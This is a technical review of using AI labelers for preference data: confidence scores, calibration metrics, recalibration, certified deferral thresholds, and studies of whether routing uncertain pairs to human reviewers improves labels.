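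The estimated epistemic uncertainty followed the model's actual error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.66, and had almost no relation to how random the die was (0.08). As the method used more rolls of each die, up to ten, its epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while its aleatoric estimate hardly changed. But Lail gave the regression direct information about how informative each type of description was, an advantage that developers don't have when labeling preference pairs.

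The next test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The model predicted how human labels would split among these three answers. Its predictions were about three times as far off as sampling noise alone would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged 90.3. Each item started with 0 to 10 human labels, and Lail used different rules to choose a tenth of the items to receive more. Lail then added up how much the extra labels reduced the error in the estimated splits for the chosen items.

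| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest human labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the model's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by entropy or stated confidence was no better than choosing at random. Epistemic uncertainty did much better, but so did simply picking the items with the fewest labels. The regression had given nearly every item the same trust, about five pseudo-labels, so the ranking by epistemic uncertainty largely followed the label counts. The 15.0 figure also came from an exploratory comparison. The version Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7, and its lead over entropy could have been due to chance.

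This leaves the most relevant case for preference labeling untested. A new labeling loop has no human labels on any pair, so a fewest-labels-first rule can't rank them. The ranking then depends on estimating where the labeler's predictions are less trustworthy, and their trustworthiness varied little across ChaosNLI. If the predictions are equally trustworthy on all pairs, ranking by entropy gives nearly the same order as ranking by epistemic uncertainty, so estimating epistemic uncertainty adds little.

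### Which pairs a threshold sends to people

Jung and colleagues checked whether their AI labeler withheld its verdict on pairs that people tended to disagree about. They took 600 pairs of chatbot responses and had three to five people judge each one. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on pairs where the labeler withheld its verdict, compared with 90.2% on pairs where it gave one. The labeler's confidence score measures agreement among simulated annotators, so it should fall when people are likely to disagree.

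The gap is bigger than it looks, because three reviewers match their own majority 75% of the time on average even when people are equally divided on a pair. If a share p of people prefer one response, the reviewers' expected match rate is 1 − p(1 − p). If every pair had three reviewers and every pair in a group had the same split, the reported figures would imply that a new reviewer matches the wider majority about 75% of the time on withheld pairs and 89% on accepted ones.

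Jung and colleagues reasonably treat the gap as a good sign. Someone who is only testing models can leave out contested pairs and lose little. But a developer who pays for a human verdict on each withheld pair is spending money on the pairs where a single verdict settles least. Deferring on those pairs can still help if the labeler is right less than 75% of the time, and the average probably includes both contested pairs and some that the labeler merely misunderstood.

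Other kinds of labeling show a similar pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less. As labelers improve, their epistemic uncertainty should shrink, and contested pairs will make up a larger share of the pairs they defer to humans.

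But some labelers don't detect human disagreement at all. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of human preference labels. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases with only slight preferences. In the set with more disagreement, an AI judge that could declare a tie instead picked a winner on 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. Standard reward models were no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. With a labeler like this, many contested pairs would never reach a reviewer, and the training set would treat one side's preference as the right answer.

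### Whose verdict counts

A good reply to the complaint that deferral wastes reviewers on contested pairs is that human judgment matters most on these pairs, because a model shouldn't settle people's disagreements about values for them. If so, reviewers are being asked to decide the standard, and their accuracy is irrelevant.

The reply is right about who should decide, but one reviewer's verdict doesn't achieve it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. A split means something different in each role:

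| Role | Example | What a split means | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Noise, which the developer can overrule | People who judge as the developer would |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Some annotators are wrong | Experts |
| Evidence about views | Are these song lyrics offensive? | The split is itself the finding | A representative sample |
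| Authority | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | A dispute that needs a fair decision | A representative group |

A single reviewer who happens to receive the pair has no special standing in any of these roles. Coyne finds it implausible that one annotator has authority just by being an annotator, and argues that authority requires a random or representative group and the developer's consent to be bound by that group. Developers can also undermine the role they intend annotators to play. For example, removing annotators who disagree with the company makes sense when annotators are meant to extend the company's own judgment, but it defeats an attempt to learn what the community thinks.

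The human majority depends on which annotators are in the pool. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether an AI judge can stand in for human annotators without reducing their agreement. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the test pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Instructing the judge to represent a particular group doesn't reliably fix this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) finds that such instructions move judges closer to some groups and further from others, with little change on average.

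### What to collect on a contested pair

Developers first need to know whether disagreement between annotators reflects different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it. Others interpret the question differently, for example taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Showing annotators the same pair again later can reveal that they have no real preference, but it won't reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently, because they may apply their interpretation consistently.

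Several people should judge each contested pair, and they should be able to say that both responses are acceptable. When people are evenly split on a pair, three reviewers will still all agree a quarter of the time, and five will one time in sixteen. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing people to choose one option hides cases where they find more than one reasonable. In its test on toxic comments, the usual validation method selected an AI judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for these cases.

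Reviewers should also give reasons, because a preference label alone leaves them out, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes. Reasons can become a written rule that settles many pairs. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank responses to prompts likely to divide opinion and explain their choices. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for model behavior. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the standard, and OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and rejected or postponed others. In Coyne's terms, the public provided evidence while OpenAI kept the authority. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

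The disagreement behind a rule should stay on record, because the rule can hide it. A rule can also represent a group fairly well and still be wrong about many of its members. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published its criteria in two forms. One keeps the conflicting criteria, about 15 per prompt, and the other reduces them to at most four compatible ones. In a follow-up study, scores based on either form matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time.

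A recorded split can also go into training. In the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can replace the single winner with the share p of people who preferred response A:

loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability equals p, so training on a 50/50 pair moves the two scores closer together. In practice, this may not be enough to identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's vote, and the models still couldn't identify them. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, with an AUROC of 0.615 on one dataset and 0.582 on the other, and it lost no accuracy in predicting preferences. These results are better than chance but too weak to replace asking several people.

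## Measuring confidence and setting the threshold

Developers have to build a confidence score from the language model's output or from a second model, and then use human labels to decide how high the score must be before they accept the model's verdict.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of a confidence score is the label probability, which Bai and colleagues read off for the answers A and B. If A gets 0.92, the verdict is A and the confidence score is 0.92. Some companies don't show users these probabilities. A developer can then ask the model for a stated confidence, a number it gives along with its verdict.

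Both scores can change with the order of the two responses, so *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the labeler judge each pair in both orders and averages the label probabilities. If a response gets a probability of 0.95 when it comes first but 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65. Much of the 0.95 came from the response's position, and with a threshold of 0.8, the pair now goes to a human.

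Another source is agreement among repeated samples, such as the 50 verdicts per sentence that Jain and colleagues collected. Agreement measures consistency, but a labeler with a firm misconception is consistently wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this problem in small models answering factual questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. One model, Qwen3 4B, showed almost no spread on many questions, but it got some of these questions right and others wrong.

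Jung and colleagues vary the prompt instead, using what they call simulated annotators. They show the labeler five past preference labels from one human annotator and ask how that person would judge the new pair. They repeat this for four other annotators and average the probabilities. If the five probabilities for response A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25, the labeler chooses A with a confidence of 0.70.

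A developer can also train a separate estimator to predict whether the labeler's verdict is right, using pairs that people have labeled. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple estimator on the model's internal representation of each question. It gave different scores to many answers that sampling scored the same. Sampling predicted errors better for Llama 3.2 3B, while the trained estimator did better for Qwen3 4B. Combining the two usually worked best.

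In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train an estimator on top of simulated annotators. They run the labeler with every selection of each annotator's examples, and a small neural network combines the resulting probabilities into one score. During training, the network scores one pair the labeler got right and one it got wrong, and is penalized unless the right one scores higher by a certain margin. A wider margin is harder to achieve in training but makes the ranking more likely to hold on new pairs, so the method adjusts the margin during training. Five annotators with five examples each allow 155 selections, so scoring one pair takes 155 runs of the labeler instead of five.

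### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a labeler has judged five pairs and got three right, and a developer has scored its confidence by two methods.

| Label | Right? | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | no | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a developer sorts the labels into bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of labels that are right:

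ECE = sum over bins of (labels in bin / all labels) × |share right − average score|

All five scores from method 1 fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.97, but only 60% of the labels are right, so the ECE is 0.37. Method 2 has an ECE of 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Method 1 gets (0.01² + 0.02² + 0.97² + 0.04² + 0.95²) / 5 = 0.37, and method 2 gets 0.24. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes a method for giving right and wrong labels the same confidence score, but in this example the penalty for overconfidence is much larger.

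AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Three right labels and two wrong ones make six pairs. Method 1 scores the right label higher in five of them, for an AUROC of 0.83. Method 2 ties on all six, for an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Method 1 is worse than method 2 on ECE and the Brier score, but only method 1 can support deferral. A threshold of 0.8 would accept all five of method 1's labels, including the two errors, but a threshold of 0.975 would accept only two labels, both correct. With method 2, any threshold accepts either all the labels or none.

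Real labelers show the same pattern. Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, a collection of human judgments on pairs of chatbot answers. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.114 and an AUROC of 0.450. The probability averaged over both orders of the answers had a worse ECE, 0.174, but a much better AUROC, 0.777. A developer who chose between them by ECE would pick the stated confidence, which is slightly worse than chance at selecting which pairs to defer.

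A confidence score with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the one threshold a developer uses, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds. For example, when Phillips and colleagues ranked Ministral 8B's answers to biomedical questions by sampling-based scores, they couldn't get the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly all the answers, because some wrong answers had the highest confidence.

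### How the sources compare

The results of Jung and colleagues are a useful starting point, although their models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B) are now several generations old. These are their figures for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answers to general instructions:

| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
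| Simulated annotators with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Simulated annotators more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE). The improvement was even larger for the weakest model, Mistral-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075. In the row with random labels, the researchers kept the example pairs but assigned the preferences by coin toss, and they still got about 85% of the improvement in ECE. This suggests that the name is misleading, since most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over several different prompts and little from information about what the annotators like.

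Averaging methods that need less computation can do at least as well. In tests by Badshah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.600 on MT-Bench with simulated annotators and 0.777 with averaging over the two orders, which takes only two runs.

Learned ranking improves on simulated annotators at a higher price. Jin and colleagues report these AUROCs for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Data | Label probability | Simulated annotators | Learned ranking |
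|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' own questions) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

They trained a separate estimator for each combination of dataset and labeler, using about 3,000 extra examples for each. In the example of 10,000 pairs, a threshold of 0.8 sends about the same number to people. Training an estimator makes more sense for a developer who will use the same labeler on the same kind of pair for a long time.

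Another option is a model built to return probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that outputs a verdict and a probability for each possible label, but no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 3,744 benchmark items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. GPT-6 is more accurate overall, but it had to state its confidence as a number, and that number was 0.9 or higher for 25–41% of its errors on preference pairs, compared with 12–21% for JEV.

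JEV's scores were less reliable when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, with an AUROC of 0.76 on those pairs compared with 0.84 on pairs written in matching styles. Most of these benchmarks have answers that are objectively right or wrong, so the results are weaker evidence about pairs on which people's tastes differ.

### Recalibrating the scores

A developer with some human-labeled pairs can convert raw scores into better calibrated ones. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. It turns a score c into log-odds, divides by T, and turns the result back into a probability:

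new score = σ( log[c / (1 − c)] / T )

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. The developer picks the T that makes the observed human verdicts most probable. In the example with five labels, a T of 8.6 would lower method 1's 0.97 to 0.60. The five new scores would range from about 0.58 to 0.63, in the same order as before.

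Platt scaling uses two numbers:

new score = σ(a × raw score + b)

The constant b can raise or lower all the scores together, which temperature scaling can't do. The raw score also doesn't have to be a probability, so a rating from 1 to 10 would work. If the raw score is in log-odds, temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0.

Isotonic regression maps raw scores to calibrated scores without a fixed formula, requiring only that a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated score. Suppose a developer has 100 labels at each of the raw scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares of correct labels are 0.55, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.90. The middle two shares are out of order, so the method pools them and assigns 0.70 to both scores. It can fit any rising curve, but it also fits noise when there are few labels, so temperature or Platt scaling is safer in that case.

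None of these methods reverses the order of two scores, provided that a in Platt scaling is positive. Recalibration therefore can't reduce the number of errors among, say, the 7,000 pairs with the highest scores, because they remain the same 7,000 pairs. Recalibration matters when a rule treats the score as a probability. Chow's rule does this when it derives a threshold from the cost of asking a human, and so does any rule that subtracts the AI's chance of being right from the human's. A developer who instead picks the threshold by checking accepted labels against human ones only needs scores that rank the pairs well.

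### Scores that are wrong for one group

In the example of 10,000 pairs, 3,500 have a score of 0.85, and 85% of those labels are right. Suppose that in 1,000 of them the labeler chose a response from a model of its own family and was right only 75% of the time, while in the other 2,500 it was right 89% of the time. The average is still 85%, so the difference doesn't show up in the ECE. Temperature, Platt and isotonic recalibration can't correct for it, because they give all 3,500 pairs the same new score.

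Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, at each level of confidence. The usual procedure is to find a group and a range of scores where the average score is too high or too low, shift those scores, and repeat until no large gap remains. In the example, this would move the 1,000 pairs to 0.75 and the other 2,500 to 0.89. A threshold of 0.8 would then defer the 1,000 pairs to humans, leaving 450 errors in the 6,000 accepted labels, or 7.5% instead of 10%.

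*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to AI labelers. Its groups are based on a response's position, its length compared with the other response, and whether it comes from the labeler's own model family. The method can also find unnamed groups because it receives a numerical summary of how the two responses differ. The tests used five sets of preference pairs, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the labeler stating its own confidence.

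Multicalibration reduced the worst calibration error among the groups by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Existing methods for correcting such biases reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those methods don't learn from human labels, so the comparison favors multicalibration, but multicalibration also beat ordinary recalibration methods that do. Specifying which groups the method should check reduced the error further on every dataset, by about a third on average for length. The labeler's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, because some corrected scores crossed 0.5 and reversed the verdict.

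The gains were smaller on the two smallest datasets, and rare groups are hard to correct because they have few human labels to learn from. The method also uses human labels as its standard, so if annotators favor long answers for no good reason, the corrected scores will reflect that bias.

### Certifying a threshold

To choose a threshold by results, Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, a random sample of pairs with human labels. For any threshold, they count the accepted pairs in this sample, n, and the disagreements among them, k. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so they compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

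upper bound = the largest rate R for which the chance of k or fewer disagreements in n pairs is at least δ

The developer sets δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. The method is exact because it uses the binomial distribution without an approximation.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the developer wants a disagreement rate of at most 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of no disagreements in n pairs would be 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.109 for 21 pairs and 0.098 for 22, so 22 accepted pairs with no disagreements are enough. With one disagreement the developer needs 38 pairs, because

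0.9³⁸ + 38 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁷ = 0.018 + 0.077 = 0.095

With two disagreements, the number is 52. The acceptable disagreement rate rises as the sample grows, reaching 7.7% for 350 accepted pairs, or 27 disagreements.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 200 thresholds, the developer would then need 73 pairs without a disagreement instead of 22. Jung and colleagues avoid this stricter requirement with fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes for prediction systems in general. The developer tests thresholds from highest to lowest, using the full δ each time, until one fails, and then uses the last one that passed.

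Suppose the developer in the example draws a calibration set of 500 pairs, and its results match the true rates as closely as possible:

| Threshold | Accepted calibration pairs | Disagreements | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 175 | 9 | 8.0% |
| 0.85 | 350 | 35 | 12.4% |
| 0.70 | 425 | 58 | 16.0% |

With a target of 10%, only the threshold of 0.95 passes, and coverage is 35%. With a target of 15%, the threshold of 0.85 also passes, and coverage is 70%. The true disagreement rate at 0.85 is exactly 10%, but a threshold passes the test only if its rate is some margin below the target. A calibration set of 2,500 pairs would lower the bound to about 11%, but would require 2,000 more human labels.

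A developer cannot meet some error targets at high coverage, no matter how many labels it collects. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that any method must reject as (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the error rate over all cases and α is the target error rate. The labeler in the example is wrong on 19% of all pairs, so a target of 10% means deferring at least 10% of them. Deferring only 10% would require confidence scores that rank 1,000 wrong labels below every right one.

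Jung and colleagues tested the whole procedure on pairs from Chatbot Arena, with 500 calibration pairs, δ at 0.1 and a target of 85% agreement. They chained three labelers (Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo), each with its own threshold and a third of δ. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain accepted 63.2% of pairs on average and met the target in 91.0% of splits. When they used GPT-4-turbo alone and chose the threshold by the observed rate, without an upper bound, it accepted 60.9% of pairs but met the target in only 54.4% of splits. When they trusted the scores and set the threshold at 0.85, 0.1% of splits met the target.

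A safety margin also helps when the sample is small. Li and colleagues use JEV to settle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to GPT-6. With about 100 items labeled by humans or benchmarks, choosing the confidence threshold by observed accuracy carried a 45% risk of ending up more than two percentage points below GPT-6. Choosing it by a lower confidence bound on accuracy reduced that risk to about 5%.

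Badshah and colleagues use a less demanding test, which accepts a threshold if k is at most αn − 1. With a target of 10%, ten pairs with no disagreements are enough, or 20 with one. Their guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only the average disagreement rate over many possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues guarantee that at least nine calibration sets in ten will give a threshold that meets the target. In tests with a 10% target, the average disagreement rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual calibration sets probably lead to disagreement rates above 10%. Coverage ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, an easier benchmark.

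Even the average can exceed the limit if the scores carry no information. Suppose a labeler is wrong on 12% of pairs and gives every pair the same score. With 100 calibration pairs, the test accepts every label if it finds nine or fewer disagreements. That happens more than a fifth of the time, and the accepted labels then have a true disagreement rate of 12%.

### When disagreement doesn't fall steadily with confidence

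Jung and colleagues justify fixed-sequence testing by noting that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin and colleagues treat this as an assumption that the guarantee depends on, and they show cases that violate it. With Llama3-8B and simulated annotators on Chatbot Arena, for example, raising the threshold sometimes lowered agreement among the accepted pairs. Kotte proves that the guarantee holds without this assumption.

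Kotte is right. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate is above the target. Because the scan stops at the first failure, it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the way down passes its test. Which threshold that is doesn't depend on the calibration labels the developer draws, so it passes with a probability of at most δ. The disagreement rates at lower thresholds don't affect this bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already pointed out that any order of testing is valid if the developer fixes it without looking at the calibration data. The confusion may come from Jung and colleagues' proof, which skips the step Kotte supplies and applies a bound for one fixed threshold directly to a threshold chosen from the data.

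An irregular pattern does affect power, the chance of certifying a threshold that is good. Suppose the AI mislabels 6 of the 40 calibration pairs that score above 0.98 (15%) and 16 of the 400 that score above 0.9 (4%). A scan that starts at 0.98 fails immediately, so every pair is deferred to humans, while a scan that starts at 0.9 passes easily because the error rate there is much lower.

Very high thresholds also fail when they accept too few pairs. Kotte tests only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration cases, a rule that depends on the scores and not on the human labels. With the exact bound, a target of 10% and a δ of 0.1, the minimum would have to be at least 22 cases, and a higher minimum would allow one or two disagreements. Angelopoulos and colleagues also let a developer start the scan at several points and divide δ among them. With five starting points, each point needs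 38 pairs with no disagreements.

Jin and colleagues cite their success rates as evidence for their view. With a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 0.1, one chain of labelers using simulated annotators met the target in 90.2% of splits on Chatbot Arena, but in only 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF. With label probabilities, the rate on HH-RLHF was 0%, although the chain still accepted 58.6% of pairs. Irregular scores can't explain these low rates, because a correctly run test on random splits of the same data should succeed about 90% of the time however poor the scores are, apart from some noise in the test sets. Other possible causes include a scan that continues past a failure and calibration pairs that differ from the test pairs.

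Learned ranking is still useful, whether or not the guarantee depends on it, because better ranking puts more of the errors below the threshold. On the same four datasets and with the same chain, it raised the success rate by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points and coverage by 1.8 to 5.9 points compared with simulated annotators.

### An average over accepted pairs

The guarantee covers the average disagreement rate over all accepted pairs, not the rate for any single pair or group, and it applies only to new pairs that resemble the calibration set. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 has an average rate of 10%, but the rate is 5% for pairs with a score of 0.95, 15% for pairs with a score of 0.85, and 25% for the 1,000 pairs where the labeler chose a response from its own family. A developer could truthfully certify an overall rate below 12% and still train a model on those 1,000 labels, a quarter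 of which are wrong.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the human labels in the calibration set. Chatbot Arena has one label per pair, so the 85% target there meant agreement with one person. If people split 75/25 on a pair, a labeler that picks the majority's choice still disagrees with one person in four.

A developer who needs the guarantee to hold for particular groups can certify each one separately. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange the groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow groups such as hard questions in one subject. They divide δ by the number of groups so that all the guarantees hold together. With five groups, a δ of 0.1 becomes 0.02 for each, and certifying a rate below 10% takes at least 38 accepted pairs in every group instead of 22 in total.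 Each new question is checked first against the threshold for its most specific group. If it fails, it can still pass the threshold for a broader group. The researchers set the broader thresholds using only the questions not accepted in narrower groups. These questions are harder than average, so a threshold based on all the questions would be too lenient for them.

The tests used small models answering multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the error limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. On a set of school science questions, separate thresholds for each group never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for two of the three models. But the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, the method either rejected everything or still slightly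 exceeded the limit in the worst group.

The protection covers only the groups the developer defined. Smaller groups would make the protection more specific, but each needs its own human labels, and Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples.

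## Whether routing produces better labels than AI alone

A certified threshold limits the errors among accepted labels, but whether the full set of labels improves also depends on how well people label the deferred pairs. Complementarity means that humans and AI together are more accurate than either alone. In tests with real reviewers, the AI has usually been more accurate than the reviewers, so routing has to beat the AI alone to achieve complementarity.

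### What a gain requires

Routing changes labels only on the deferred pairs, so

gain = share deferred × (human accuracy on deferred pairs − AI accuracy on deferred pairs)

In the example of 10,000 pairs, the AI labeler is right on 1,800 of the 3,000 deferred pairs, or 60%. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI was. They correct 960 of its 1,200 errors but also overturn 360 of its 1,800 correct labels. This adds 600 correct labels on net and raises accuracy over all 10,000 pairs from 81% to 87%. Reviewers who are right 55% of the time would lower accuracy to 79.5%.

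Routing therefore improves the labels only if two conditions hold. First, the AI's confidence must be lower on the pairs it is more likely to get wrong. If the developer deferred 3,000 pairs at random, the AI would be right on 81% of them, and the same reviewers would make the labels slightly worse. Second, the reviewers must be right where the AI is wrong. If they made exactly the same mistakes as the AI, they would also be right on 60% of the low-confidence pairs, and the labels would not change.

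### A gain on fact-checking

Both conditions held when Jain and colleagues had their AI rater and online workers check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web for evidence. The 475 workers rated the sentences without seeing the AI's output, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence. The study treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the correct answer.

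| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routed | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The formula reproduces the gain:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points

The AI made roughly 236 errors. The deferred sentences were 15% of the data and contained 111 of those errors (47%). The other 125 stayed in the accepted labels. People mislabeled about 80 of the deferred sentences, so the routed set has about 206 errors, about 30 fewer than the AI made alone.

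The gain took about 60 hours of work, or two hours for each additional correct sentence. That estimate is based on 1,540 ratings (280 sentences rated an average of 5.5 times each) at the workers' average speed of 25 an hour. Using one rating per sentence would take less work but be less accurate. In a later round, individual workers were right on about 67% of the deferred sentences, which would give a gain of 1.0 point.

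Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, and they acknowledge having had no separate data for choosing it. This probably inflates the result a little, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone. When more practiced workers rated the sentences again later, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This is a useful check on the human ratings, but it used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

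### Almost no gain on harder questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied routing in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, another project Jain directed. They started with 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and web search. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, took the most common answer, and adjusted its average stated confidence using isotonic regression. Three online workers also answered each question. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was right 98.3% of the time, leaving 1,586 items. They used 40% of these for calibration and setting thresholds, and tested on the other 952.

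The best routing rule was right on 69.3% of the test items, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the human majority. Its 0.4-point gain over the AI amounts to four items, three from the web-search questions and one from the science questions. The rule used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the humans' confidence was above another. A simpler rule that used only a threshold on the AI's confidence reached 69.2%.

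People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. A perfect router would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy, and the real one achieved about a twentieth of that possible improvement over AI alone.

The study is too small to provide much evidence about a gain of this size. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues put its post-hoc power at 5.4%, which is the chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant gain if the true gain equaled the observed one. A test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result about that often when there is no effect. They had aimed for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect an effect like the one Jain and colleagues found, but only 952 were left for testing after the split. Detecting a gain of 0.4 points with 90% power would take roughly 25,000 items, assuming that routing changes whether the answer is right on 4% of them.

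So the result doesn't show whether routing works, but it does limit how large the gain can be. The routing rules sent at most about 7% of the test items to people. Even if the human or the AI, but not both, was right on every one of those items, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.3 to +2.1 points. A gain of 3 points from these rules is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 1.6 points, as on the fact-checking task, remains possible, and so does a small loss.

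### Why the two results differ

The study also reports accuracy on the 122 test items where the AI was least confident. These can be compared with the 280 sentences that Jain and colleagues deferred, as both groups are about 13–15% of their test sets.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu, Dahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| AI accuracy, least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
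| Human majority, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Human majority, least confident items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI's lead over all items | 7.1 points | 19.0 points |
| How much further the AI's accuracy fell than the humans' | 17.9 points | 16.5 points |

In both studies, the AI's accuracy fell much further than the humans' on the items where the AI was unsure, and the gap between the two drops was similar. That gap was more than enough to erase the AI's overall lead of 7.1 points on the fact-checking task, but not quite enough to erase its 19-point lead on the harder questions. Most of the difference between the two results seems to come from the size of the AI's overall lead.

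Xu, Dahmani and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the confidence score. They conclude that the main bottleneck is routing items to people when it matters, rather than human accuracy as such. The results partly support this. On the 122 items, only people were right on 19 and only the AI was right on 22, so a router that could tell these apart would have raised accuracy from 37.7% to 53.3%. But this requires predicting whether people or the AI will be right, and a better estimate of the AI's own accuracy doesn't provide that. The AI's confidence did identify items it was likely to get wrong, but people were likely to get those items wrong too.

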